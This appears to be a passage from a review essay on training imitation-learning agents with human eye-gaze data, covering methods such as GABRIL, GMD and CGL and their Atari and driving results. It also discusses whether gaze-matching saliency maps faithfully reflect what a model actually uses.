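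Gaze can also control dropout, a training technique that switches off random units in a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on a few of them. *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced gaze-modulated dropout (GMD), which switches off units far from the driver's predicted gaze more often than units near it. When the trained network drives, it keeps every unit but multiplies each unit's output by the probability of keeping that unit during training (*Utilizing Eye Gaze to Enhance the Generalization of Imitation Networks*, 2019), so regions far from the gaze still have less influence.

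AGIL, ViSaRL and GMD need a gaze map whenever the agent acts. No human is present to supply one, so a second network must predict it, and that network's errors affect the agent's actions. Other methods use gaze only in training. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) calls such gaze data privileged information, which a model has while it learns but not afterwards.

Coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) is a method of this kind, from Saran, Short and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*. It takes the coarse grids in the network's last convolutional layer and combines them into one map that sums to one. It then calculates the KL divergence from the human gaze map to this map and adds it to the ordinary training loss:

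L = −(1 − α) · log π(a|s) + α · KL(gaze map, network map)

The first term is small when the policy π gives a high probability to the expert's action a in state s. α sets the balance between the two terms. Saran and colleagues chose KL divergence, as Guo and colleagues did, because it mainly penalizes the agent for neglecting what the expert looked at.

GRIL, developed for flying drones, trains one network to predict both the expert's action and gaze coordinates. The two predictions share most of the network, so features that help predict gaze can also be used to choose the action.

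Biswas and colleagues instead make two altered copies of each driving image. In one copy they blur what the driver looked at, and in the other they blur everything else. They feed the original and both copies to the network and measure how far each copy's internal features are from the original's. If d₁ is the distance when the ungazed regions are blurred and d₂ the distance when the gazed regions are blurred, the loss is

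L = max(d₁ − d₂ + m, 0)

where m is a margin. With d₁ = 0.5, d₂ = 0.8 and m = 1, the loss is 0.7. It reaches zero only when blurring the gazed regions changes the features more than blurring the rest does, by at least the margin. This approach doesn't depend on having convolutional layers, so it could also work for a policy that receives a list of objects as tokens.

### GABRIL

GABRIL, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues published in July 2025, pushes an agent's internal activity to match the expert's gaze directly. It uses its multi-frame gaze map as a mask g. For frame i, with k frames on either side, the formula is:

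gᵢ ∝ Σⱼ α^|j| · N((xᵢ₊ⱼ, yᵢ₊ⱼ), γ²β^(−2|j|)), for j from −k to k

N is a Gaussian bump centred on the gaze point, and γ is its width. α controls how quickly the bumps fade from frame to frame, and β controls how quickly they widen. Banayeeanzade and colleagues set β to 0.99. They set α to 0.7 for Atari and 0.8 for driving. They then scale the mask to run from 0 to 1. The mask can use gaze from future frames because the agent needs the mask only during training.

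The agent has two parts, an image encoder ψ and an action predictor f. GABRIL extracts a predicted gaze map from the encoder with a fixed calculation φ:

1. Run the frame through the encoder to get a stack of coarse grids.
2. Take the absolute value of every entry and average across the grids, which gives a single grid of activity.
3. Apply a softmax, so that the grid sums to one.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the frame.

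The gaze loss L_GP is the average squared difference between this map and the mask. The full loss adds it to the behaviour-cloning loss, with a weight λ:

L = L_BC + λL_GP

A Breakout frame might have four regions: the ball, the paddle, the background and a printed number showing the previous action, with a gaze mask of 1 on the ball, 0.2 on the paddle and 0 elsewhere. An encoder with average activity of 2 on the ball, 1 on the paddle and 0 elsewhere produces a map of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, for a gaze loss of 0.04. If the activity of 2 is on the number instead, with none on the ball, the loss is 0.31. At the Atari setting of λ = 10, these add 0.4 and 3.1 to the total loss. Relying on the number may still lower L_BC, but it now raises the gaze loss. Unlike CGL, this loss also directly penalizes activity in places the expert ignored.

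Banayeeanzade and colleagues support the design with a proposition about robustness. They divide everything behind an image into causal factors S, which a good agent needs, and confounders T, which merely go along with the expert's actions. A policy is robust if setting T to a different value, with S held fixed, leaves the distribution of its actions unchanged. The proposition states that a policy is robust under two conditions:

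- The expert's gaze does not depend on the confounders. With S fixed, changing T leaves the distribution of g the same.
- The gaze predictor is exact and invertible, so that g = φ(ψ(o)) for every image o, and the encoder's output can be recovered from g alone.

In the proof, the agent's action is f(ψ(o)). If φ is invertible, then ψ(o) = φ⁻¹(g), so the action is f(φ⁻¹(g)), which depends only on the gaze mask g. Changing the confounders doesn't change the distribution of masks, so it can't change the distribution of actions.

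Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Experts sometimes look at distractions. An invertible φ would also be undesirable, because an encoder that keeps only the information in the gaze mask loses most of what an agent needs. For example, the mask may be the same whether the ball is moving left or right, but the correct move is different. Robustness alone doesn't make a policy useful, since a policy that always chooses the same action is also perfectly robust.

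The actual φ averages many grids into one, so a lot of information can pass through the encoder without appearing in the map, including information about a confounder if its activity is weak. The proposition is therefore a reason to try this loss, but it guarantees nothing about a trained agent, so the case for GABRIL depends on experiments.

### Results in Atari games

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL on 15 Atari games, each in a normal version and a version with the previous action printed on the frame. For each method and game, they trained eight agents and ran each 100 times. The table shows the average gain in score over plain behaviour cloning.

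| Method | Use of gaze | Normal games | With planted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSaRL | Extra input channel | −11.8% | −1.4% |
| AGIL | Masked second input | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Contrastive blurring | Training loss | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| CGL | Training loss | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GRIL | Predicted with the action | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GMD | Guides dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | Training loss | 13.0% | 27.1% |
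| OREO | None | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD + GABRIL | Dropout and loss | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| OREO + GABRIL | Training loss | 21.9% | 29.3% |

In normal games, GABRIL did no better on average than OREO, which needs no eye tracker. In games with the planted number, GABRIL's gain was more than twice OREO's. This fits the theory, since gaze should help more when there is more causal confusion to prevent. GRIL, GMD and AGIL also gained more in the games with the number, but CGL and contrastive blurring did not.

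The last row of the table is probably its best evidence for gaze. Adding GABRIL to OREO raised the gain from 11.3 to 29.3 percent with the planted number, and from 13.0 to 21.9 percent without it. Expert gaze therefore improved results beyond what randomly hiding objects achieved.

Even so, training on gaze recovered only part of the lost score. In Q*bert, behaviour cloning scored 8,646 without the planted number and 3,597 with it, while GABRIL scored 5,840 with it. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL agents trained with the number scored lower than plain agents trained without it.

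A printed number is also an unusually easy confounder to rule out using gaze, because it stays in one place and has nothing to do with the game. When Saran and colleagues ran a similar test on Atari-HEAD, they added the number after the recording. The players never saw it, so their gaze could not depend on it, and the first condition of the proposition holds automatically. By contrast, a driver can see a real dashboard light and may glance at it. Biswas and colleagues draw a related contrast between planted symbols and city driving, where misleading information isn't confined to one part of the image.

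Banayeeanzade and colleagues also identify a kind of confusion that GABRIL isn't designed to fix. An agent that receives several past frames can work out the expert's last action from them and repeat it. A map of where to look can't remove the misleading information, because that information is in the changes between frames, often in the objects the expert is watching. De Haan and colleagues' example of a driving network that did worse when given the car's recent path is a problem of this kind.

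Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GABRIL's improvement over behaviour cloning in Atari games is around 179 percent more than that of other methods. This figure compares gains over behaviour cloning, so it does not mean that GABRIL's agents score 179 percent more points. For example, if one method scores 5 percent more than behaviour cloning and another scores 14 percent more, the second gain is 180 percent larger, but the second score is only about 9 percent higher.

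The published averages don't reproduce the figure either. GRIL is the next best of the methods that add a gaze objective to training. GABRIL's gain is 150 percent larger than GRIL's in normal games (13.0 against 5.2) and 112 percent larger in games with the planted number (27.1 against 12.8). GMD does better than GRIL, and GABRIL's gain is 35 and 51 percent larger than GMD's in those two settings, respectively.

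### Why earlier studies reported larger gains

Zhang and colleagues reported that AGIL improved scores on Atari-HEAD by an average of 115 percent. In GABRIL's tables, AGIL improves scores by 3.5 percent in normal games and 8.0 percent in games with the planted number. CGL's gain shrinks by an even larger factor, from 95 percent in Saran and colleagues' main test to 1.4 percent there.

Part of the reason is that a game with a tiny starting score can dominate an average of percentage gains. In Breakout, AGIL raised the score from 1.3 to 16.1 points, a gain of 1,138 percent, while the human players averaged 440 points. Without Breakout, AGIL's average gain falls to about 62 percent, and the median over all 20 games is about 52 percent. CGL's average depends similarly on Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200. CGL's average gain over the other 19 games is 42 percent.

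Saran and colleagues also found that AGIL's second branch helps even without gaze. They trained the same two-branch network but gave both branches the ordinary frame. With 300 minutes of demonstrations, this network beat behaviour cloning by 28 percent, while AGIL beat it by 52 percent. With 15 minutes, the gains were 1 percent for this network and 10 percent for AGIL. More than half of AGIL's gain with 300 minutes of demonstrations may therefore have come from its bigger network.

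The gaze map could also have given the policies information about motion. The gaze predictor received four consecutive frames, but the policies in these tests received only one, and a single frame of Breakout doesn't show which way the ball is going. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned the number of input frames for each method, which could remove this advantage. In their tests, AGIL scored slightly lower than behaviour cloning in Breakout, 6.2 against 6.8.

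The datasets also differ. Atari-HEAD has about 350 minutes of play per game, and GABRIL's has about 77, from different players and at a different pace. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also set the game to repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, which makes precise play harder. Their behaviour-cloning agents scored more than Zhang and colleagues' agents in Seaquest and Alien but less than half as much in Road Runner and Demon Attack. The smaller gains show that a gain measured in one setup can't be assumed in another, but with so many differences between the studies, they don't prove that the original gains were wrong.

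Saran and colleagues' figures for causal confusion need the same caution. With the previous action printed on the frame as a number, CGL agents outscored behaviour cloning by an average of 571 percent. Almost all of that comes from the game H.E.R.O., where behaviour cloning fell to 110 points and CGL reached 10,038. The average without H.E.R.O. is 100 percent, and the median over all games is 49 percent. It is more informative to compare how much each method's score dropped when the number was added. Behaviour cloning lost 48 percent on average, and CGL lost 34 percent.

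They also tested whether gaze was better than a map of whatever had just moved. They used a form of imitation in which the agent sees only the expert's frames and has to infer the actions. With 300 minutes of data, gaze improved scores by 344 percent on average and motion by 213 percent. Centipede accounts for most of the gap. Across the 16 other games for which both gains can be calculated, gaze and motion each improved scores by about 108 percent on average. Since gaze is harder to collect than motion, this is weak evidence for using it, although many of these agents barely learned to play and the result may not apply to better ones.

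Gaze can also guide an agent that learns a reward function from demonstrations and then trains on that reward. Saran and colleagues added CGL to one such method, which uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best. In Asterix, with 30 minutes of data, the score rose from 5,023 to 66,445. The average gain across games was 390 percent, but more than half of that came from Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 to 37 points. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score fell by 40 percent, and in the frame they examined, the network had missed one of the two places where the human gaze map had high values.

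### Results in driving

Driving is a better test than a planted number because its misleading cues occur naturally. In the first driving results, Chen and colleagues reported that GMD reduced steering error by 23.5 percent compared with ordinary dropout and increased the average distance between infractions in a simulator by 58.5 percent. The tests used highway driving, which mostly involves staying in a lane.

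City driving has many more opportunities for confusion. Biswas and colleagues studied an existing driving policy that sometimes stopped at a red light, then moved off when other traffic did, while the light was still red. In one case where it failed to restart, its saliency map was concentrated on the base of the traffic light. They recorded about 70 minutes of driving by seven people in virtual reality and trained the policy further on the recordings. They then scored its driving and its gaze match, the overlap between the regions that influenced the policy's output and the regions the drivers looked at.

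| Further training | Driving score (out of 100) | Gaze overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human data, gaze loss only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human data, driving and gaze losses | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Mixed data, driving loss only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Mixed data, driving and gaze losses | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Synthetic gaze, driving and gaze losses | 10.76 | 0.13 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies trained on a mix of the human recordings and demonstrations from a hand-coded driver. Adding the gaze loss raised the driving score from 7.81 to 9.61 and increased the overlap. This supports gaze supervision, although both driving scores are very low.

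But the policy with the closest gaze match drove worst, apparently because training on gaze alone made it lose its ability to drive. The policy that drove best matched human gaze no better than the original policy did. It was trained on synthetic gaze from a simple program that usually fixated the most important object in view, ranking the car ahead first, then pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. Biswas and colleagues suggest that these synthetic fixations mark the causes more cleanly than a human's do. The synthetic gaze also came with demonstrations from the hand-coded driver, which may account for part of the improvement.

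Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested GABRIL in the driving simulator CARLA. From a benchmark of 44 tasks, they chose the 10 that seemed most likely to cause causal confusion and recorded 20 demonstrations of each, 71 minutes in all. GABRIL improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2 percent on routes from the training data and by 8.5 percent on unseen routes with different weather and lighting. It performed best of the methods they tested, and contrastive blurring came second. The similar gains on seen and unseen routes suggest that the improvement generalizes. However, they trained only one driving agent per method, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the result. They also left out OREO, which had equalled GABRIL in normal Atari games, because it trains slowly.

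*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), a later study by a group that includes all four of GABRIL's developers, used the same recordings to test whether the map has to come from a person. It replaced the gaze maps with maps from a vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images in text. The VLM is given 25 frames of a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that might appear. A separate detector finds those objects, and the VLM then selects the ones that matter for the expert's current action. The map has a bump at each selected object and fainter, wider bumps at its positions in earlier frames.

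Agents trained with the VLM maps scored 62.4 on seen routes and 30.2 on unseen ones, compared with 47.8 and 12.2 for behaviour cloning. The best gaze-trained agents scored about 2 points lower in each case, a gap smaller than the standard error of the scores. Human gaze therefore helped a great deal in this test, but the VLM maps helped at least as much and didn't require an eye tracker.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the map's source, because Gong and colleagues also used a different loss, which penalizes only activity outside the marked regions. How the map treats time mattered more than the small gap between the VLM and human gaze. Without the fading bumps from earlier frames, the VLM-trained agents' score fell to 49.8 on seen routes and 16.0 on unseen ones.

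A driver's gaze might still help with one weakness of the VLM maps. The VLM updates its choice of important objects only when an object enters or leaves the view. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore miss a pedestrian who was already visible on the pavement and then steps onto the crossing.

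## The case for letting machines look elsewhere

In the driving tests, maps from a VLM worked at least as well as maps of drivers' gaze. A more radical view is that machines shouldn't try to match human gaze at all, because people move their eyes to solve a problem that machines don't have.

People move their eyes because sharp vision covers only a small patch, and they have to remember what they saw elsewhere until they look again. An agent usually receives every pixel of the frame at once, so it doesn't have to look around to find things. Many agents also receive the last few frames. A human gaze map therefore mixes places that matter for the next action with places the player checked only to see whether they mattered or to refresh a memory. It also leaves out whatever the player tracked with peripheral vision. A loss like GABRIL's, which penalizes activity wherever the expert didn't look,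 passes both errors on to the agent.

Matching an expert's gaze is also a problem for an agent that becomes better than the expert. Suppose a network learns to read chest X-rays with biopsy results as its labels instead of radiologists' opinions. It might pick up a faint sign that no radiologist looks for. Gaze supervision would push the network away from that sign, and relying on it would lower the network's gaze-match score.

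Machines also have limits, however. Gizdov, Ullman and Harari, in *Seeing More with Less*, gave several multimodal models images that were sharp in one region and coarse elsewhere, as in human vision. Under a tight pixel limit, this raised accuracy on questions about images by up to 2.7 percent over uniform sampling. Seeing everything at once doesn't make every search easy either. *Human-Like Attention?* (2026) compared people and multimodal models on finding a target among distractors. Across 18 conditions, the models' error rates correlated with people's response times (0.91) and error rates (0.82), so some of what makes a search hard evidently comes from the image rather than the human eye.

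### Accuracy without resemblance

A study of reading gave an early sign that a network's accuracy does not always go with human-like attention. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) recorded the eye movements of 23 people who read short movie plots and answered questions about them. They tested three kinds of network on the same material: convolutional networks (CNNs), LSTMs, which read a text in order and carry a running memory, and XLNet, a transformer from 2019. For each of 32 plots, they measured the KL divergence between people's gaze on the words and the networks' attention weights, and counted how many of the nine best networks of each kind answered correctly.

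For LSTMs and CNNs, more correct answers were associated with a smaller divergence (correlations of −0.73 and −0.72). For XLNet, the correlation was −0.16 and not statistically significant. Yet XLNet was the most accurate, at 91 percent, compared with 84 for the LSTMs and 83 for the CNNs.

The missing correlation is weak evidence by itself. Sood and colleagues chose half the plots because most of the CNNs and LSTMs failed on them, and half because most succeeded, so those networks' scores varied widely. XLNet got nearly everything right, which left little variation to correlate with gaze. The direct comparison between networks is stronger evidence. XLNet's attention was further from the readers' gaze than the LSTMs' was, by a small but statistically significant margin. Some of that margin may come from the measurement, because XLNet's attention weights were extracted differently from those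 of the other two types of network. But readers also look longer at words that take more effort, such as rare ones. Gaze on a text therefore partly records human difficulty, and a network can be accurate without reproducing that.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, found a similar split across 84 image classifiers, using ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The human importance maps came from mouse input in two games, not from eye tracking. A player selects the parts of a picture that seem most useful for recognizing the object, and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible as those parts appear on a blank canvas. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player clicked it. The partner is a network in the larger game, ClickMe, which covers 196,499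 images, and another person in the smaller one, Clicktionary.

Fel and colleagues compared these maps with the classifiers' gradient maps and expressed the agreement as a percentage of the agreement between two halves of the human players. DenseNet121 matched the human maps most closely, at 38 percent. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate of the 84, classified 85.8 percent of images correctly but reached only 22 percent agreement, the same as BagNet33, which classified 63 percent correctly. Only half of the networks matched the human maps better than a single average of all those maps did, and that average mostly marks the centre of the picture.

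Because people made these maps by deliberate choice, narrow vision and short memory can't explain the trend. The accurate classifiers had come to rely on different parts of the image from those people consider important. The trend also appeared in an experiment that didn't use gradients, which matters because gradient maps are noisy and might be noisier for newer designs. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people photographs with only some of the important pixels visible, for 400 milliseconds each, and asked whether there was an animal. They measured how quickly accuracy grew as more pixels became visible. BagNet33, again among the least accurate classifiers, had the accuracy curve closest to the human one.

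Fel and colleagues consider two explanations equally likely. Recent networks may have passed human accuracy on ImageNet by using evidence that people miss, as the X-ray example would suggest, or they may exploit shortcuts in the dataset, such as a background that often appears with an object. A low match alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

The strongest reply to this finding is in the same paper. The neural harmonizer is a training method that makes a classifier's gradient map resemble the human map:

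1. Compute the network's gradient map for a training image.
2. Shrink the gradient map and the human map to several sizes, so that the comparison covers coarse layout as well as detail.
3. Rescale each map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and set negative values to zero, which leaves only the most important regions.
4. Add up the distances between the two maps at all sizes, and add a weighted version of this total to the usual classification loss.

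With the harmonizer, agreement for a vision transformer (ViT) rose from 28.7 to 72.6 percent, and its accuracy rose by 4 percent. Two CNNs, VGG16 and ResNet50, also improved in both. A third, EfficientNetB0, gained a lot of agreement but very little accuracy. In the animal test, the harmonized ViT's curve moved closer to the human one, although its training included nothing about that test.

So a classifier can become more accurate and more human-like at once, and agreement didn't have to fall as accuracy rose. The maps may not have needed to come from humans, though. A map from any source that marks the object and not the background might have helped as much, as the VLM maps did in driving. The size of the benefit is also somewhat uncertain. Fel and colleagues checked that their training recipe without the human maps reproduced published accuracy for VGG16 and ResNet50, but not for the ViT,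 which benefited most.

### How much a centre bias explains

More recent comparisons use VLMs and real eye tracking. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four small models to caption photographs, using the same data and settings for each. Each model has an encoder that processes the picture (a CNN or a ViT) and a decoder that writes the caption word by word (an LSTM or a transformer). They then compared the models' attention weights with the fixations of 49 people on 200 photographs. Of these people, 22 described the scene and 27 said what someone in the picture was paying attention to.

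The table gives each map's match with human fixations as a percentage of the average match between two people. The "corrected" columns exclude any match that a general preference for looking at the centre could explain.

| Map | Describe | Describe, corrected | Social | Social, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN + LSTM | 89 | 54 | 89 | 68 |
| ViT + LSTM | 83 | 63 | 81 | 66 |
| CNN + transformer | 61 | 48 | 74 | 54 |
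| ViT + transformer | 48 | 36 | 57 | 52 |
| Average fixations on other photographs | 94 | −3 | 74 | −2 |
| Outlines of the people in the picture | 80 | 72 | 98 | 92 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94 | 89 | 86 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66 | 32 | 76 | 54 |

In the description task, a map made by averaging everyone's fixations on the other 199 photographs reached 94 percent and beat all four trained models, although it contained no information about the picture being viewed. In the social task, where people had to pick out one person and follow that person's attention, the same kind of map reached 74 percent, compared with 89 for the best model. Correcting for centre bias lowers every model's score, but none falls to zero, so the models do share something with people beyond a tendency to look at the centre of the frame. In the description task, however, the correction lowers the best model's score from 89 to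 54.

The models with an LSTM decoder matched people much better than those with a transformer decoder, even though all four models had learned from the same data. The choice of decoder explained 43 percent of the variation in the match, and the choice of encoder explained 9 percent. The decoders also differ in size and depth, which may account for part of this. An engineer who used the match to judge what a model had learned would be measuring its architecture instead.

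The attention maps that best matched human gaze, those from the LSTM decoders, were barely selective. They spread attention nearly evenly over about 195 of the picture's 196 patches, whereas human fixations were as concentrated as an even spread over 18 to 26 patches. The LSTM maps could still score well because the main measure compares only how two maps rank the locations, and a tiny difference in weight is enough to rank one location above another. The LSTM decoders also scored higher on five other measures. Christian and colleagues suggest this is because people have to explore a new picture to discover what is worth describing, while the model processes all 196 patches at once, an explanation that fits the argument from narrow vision. A map that covers nearly everything will also cover the places people look while exploring.

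Molmo, a much larger VLM that other researchers trained, seems to be a counterexample to the idea that attention becomes less human-like in capable models. After the correction, it still reached 89 percent in the description task. But this figure comes from one attention head (one of the many sets of attention weights that a transformer computes in parallel), which Christian and colleagues selected from 784 because it matched people best. A model can contain a head like that and rely mostly on others. The training objective may matter more than size. Christian and colleagues cite Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), who found that a vision transformer's attention resembled human gaze when the model had learned from unlabelled images, but not when the same architecture had learned to classify labelled ones.

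Some reported matches are between human gaze and a model's prediction of it, rather than the model's own attention. Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, asked four VLMs to predict where people would look in 33 scenes, such as streets and corridors. The average correlations with the gaze of ten students ranged from 0.43 to 0.57. The prompt told the models to favour the centre slightly and to give priority to faces, vehicles and hazards, and Wang and Vallejo compared the results only with chance, which is a weak baseline. On Bylinskii and colleagues' photographs, a blob at the centre of the image reached a correlation of 0.38, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the pictures differ. A model could also predict human gaze well while using quite different parts of the image to answer a question.

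### Machines with a narrow view

If human gaze is a response to narrow vision, a machine with narrow vision should develop a similar gaze. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) tested this with EVA, an image classifier that takes a few glimpses in sequence, each with a sharp centre and a coarse surround, and chooses where to look next after each one. EVA receives a reward when its final classification is correct, and its training includes no human gaze data. They compared the order and position of its glimpses with human eye movements on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten categories. A score of zero on their scale is roughly what a model would get by always looking at the centre.

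They describe an "alignment tax", in which gains in accuracy tend to make glimpses less human-like. Their results for three older glimpse-taking models fit this. In each design, giving the glimpses two scales of detail instead of one made them more human-like and lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell most in a model called MRAM, from 64.2 to 58.2 percent, while its gaze score rose from 0.026 to 0.057.

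EVA's results show that a model's gaze can become more human-like without a loss of accuracy. A version with only its CNN image processor classified 70.0 percent of pictures correctly and had a gaze score of −0.023. Pan and colleagues then added two mechanisms, one that widens the search when the model is uncertain and one that controls how much each glimpse changes the classification. Accuracy rose to 79.8 percent and the gaze score to 0.064. On this scale, EVA's glimpses are about as human-like as those of Gazeformer, which learns directly from recorded human gaze and scored 0.068, although both score close to a fixed stare at the centre.

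With larger pictures, a classifier that could take in the whole image at once does worse if it has to look around through a narrow view, as a person does. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, a version of EVA with a pretrained MobileNet inside it classified 71.9 percent of images correctly. The same MobileNet classified 80.4 percent correctly when it received the whole image, and it used about a quarter of the computation.

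A robot often can't take in everything at once, because its camera covers only part of the room. Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Eye, Robot*, built EyeRobot, a robot arm with a camera that swivels like an eyeball, and let it learn where to look from the task. People first demonstrated each task by steering the arm, while a camera recorded the whole room in every direction. From this recording, a simulator can show what the eye would have seen in any direction. Training then alternates between two policies:

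- The hand policy learns by behaviour cloning to predict the demonstrated arm movement from whatever the eye is showing it.
- The eye policy learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the hand's predicted path comes to the demonstrated one.

The eye is thus rewarded for views that help the hand, without data on where a person would have looked. When the arm had to put a towel into a bucket, the eye searched for the towel, then switched to the bucket once the arm had grasped the towel. When an experimenter moved the shelf on which the arm was about to place an eraser, EyeRobot succeeded every time, while a robot with a camera fixed to its wrist succeeded in 10 percent of trials. If the shelf stayed still, the wrist-camera robot succeeded every time and EyeRobot in 60 percent of trials. Giving the eye a sharp centre reduced the average error in reaching for a stop button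 from 6.4 centimetres, with uniform resolution, to 4.4.

EyeRobot is good evidence that a robot can learn to look in useful places without human gaze data, but the robot did learn its arm movements from people. And the main version of the towel system had practised finding named objects beforehand. Without this practice it still learned to search, and its success rate was 62 percent instead of 72, a difference within the margin of error. Task reward can also teach bad habits. The robot sometimes looked left, found no towel there, and reached for an average spot on the right without checking, because the demonstrations contained few towels near the edges.

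*Gazing at Rewards* (Wang, 2025) studied a task in which people collect items of different value from a picture. They fixated on regions with higher average rewards. A model with a sharp centre of vision also learned the task by reinforcement learning and generated its own eye movements. As in EyeRobot, the limited view makes looking part of the task, so reward can directly shape where the model looks.

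### When a task leaves no choice

In some tasks, every competent system must use the same evidence. Two frames of Breakout might be identical except that the ball is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The correct moves differ, so an agent that doesn't respond to the ball will make the same move in both frames and be wrong in one. More generally, if changing one region alone changes the correct action, any agent that acts correctly in both cases must depend on that region. This may partly explain why match and score rose together in Guo and colleagues' Atari games, which have few objects and little redundancy.

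The argument fails when the same information is available in two places. At a red light, the cars ahead have usually stopped too, so a driving policy can do well in training by responding to the traffic instead of the light. The policy that Biswas and colleagues studied sometimes moved off at red when other cars did. A competent driver is forced to use the light only in situations where the light and the traffic give different cues. The information a task forces an agent to depend on therefore varies with the range of situations in which the agent has to be right.

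Even when everyone needs information from a region to do a task, a person has to look directly at it only if peripheral vision can't supply enough detail. Whether peripheral vision is enough depends on human eyes as much as on the task. Developers could find out which regions are indispensable without an eye tracker, by changing each region and working out whether the correct action changes.

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much the match between where models and people look depends on the task. Zhang gave 4,887 scenes to two VLMs with no gaze-specific training and asked them to point to the places they would examine, either to find a named object or to remember the scene. Qwen3-VL's results are typical of the two. When the object was in the scene, the model's search points had an average correlation of 0.73 with the fixations of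 people searching for the same object, but only 0.15 with those of people trying to remember the scene. When the object was absent, the correlation between model and human searches fell to 0.45.

When a stop sign is in the picture, every competent searcher can point to the same place. No single spot is correct for a missing bottle, and the remaining agreement presumably comes from shared knowledge of where bottles usually stand. In the search task, the order of the models' points matched the order of human fixations hardly better than a random shuffle did, so the models and the people chose similar places but in different orders. Attention weights from inside the models also matched human fixations less well than the points the models named.

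Language can narrow the choice in the same way. People who hear "the boy" while looking at a scene tend to look at the boy, and when they hear "will move" they look at things that move easily, such as a toy train. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) found that saliency maps from CLIP, a model that links images with text, predict these preferences.

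But VLMs and CLIP learned from pictures and text that people made, so their agreement with people may come partly from that data. Agents that learn from reward alone are a fairer test of whether any system that does a task well must attend to the same things. Guo and colleagues' Atari agents learned this way, and their attention matched expert gaze only loosely, even at the end of training.

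## The case that a match shows only resemblance

A gaze match is informative only if the gaze map shows what information the person used and the saliency map shows what the model used. Sceptics doubt both, because each map is only a proxy, and the gaze map records just where the person's eyes pointed. The two maps can agree while the person and the model rely on different information, or disagree while both rely on the same information. Sceptics therefore hold that a close match shows only that the maps look alike, and that any further conclusion needs separate evidence.

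### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers often confuse when they judge an explanation of a model. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

Suppose an agent plays Breakout with its previous action printed on the screen as a number, and chooses every move from that number alone. An expert's gaze map puts 0.70 on the ball, 0.20 on the paddle, and 0.05 each on the number and the background. A program with no access to the agent could find the ball and paddle in the frame and draw a map with the same shares. Its KL divergence from the gaze map would be 0, a perfect match. The map would be plausible but unfaithful, because the agent doesn't use the ball or paddle to choose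 its moves. A faithful map, based on what changes the agent's output, might put 0.85 on the number and 0.05 on each of the other regions. It would look wrong to a person, and its KL divergence would be 1.98. Choosing between the maps by gaze match would therefore select the unfaithful one.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against testing faithfulness with human judgement or human labels. A person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Labels reflect what the model should do, which may differ from what it does. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss language models, not gaze, but a gaze map is a human label in this sense.

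Guo and colleagues don't use gaze to check whether their saliency maps are faithful, but their choice of saliency method comes closer to that mistake. They left out gradient maps partly because these can highlight regions that contain nothing relevant to the task. But if an agent relies on an irrelevant region, a faithful map should highlight it. Rejecting methods because their maps look odd tends to make the remaining maps look more human, whatever the agents are doing. Greydanus and colleagues had a better reason for preferring blurring, which was to avoid unrealistic frames.

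### Maps from networks with random weights

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers:

- **Random weights.** As Huber and colleagues later did with Atari agents, they randomized a trained network's weights from the output layer backwards, and they computed new maps at each stage.
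- **Random labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them. This network could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gives much cleaner and more convincing pictures but was less sensitive to the model. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. They did change in the test with shuffled labels, but they still covered most of a handwritten digit, as a viewer would expect from a working classifier.

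Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no trained model, yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps and often highlighted the object that determined the class. Since people look at objects too, a map could match human gaze fairly well without containing any information about the network.

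Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the tests depend too much on the images. A picture from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contains only one digit. A trained network should respond to the digit because it determines the answer, but a random network may also respond to it just because it is there. If the two networks' maps look alike, the method that drew them isn't necessarily flawed.

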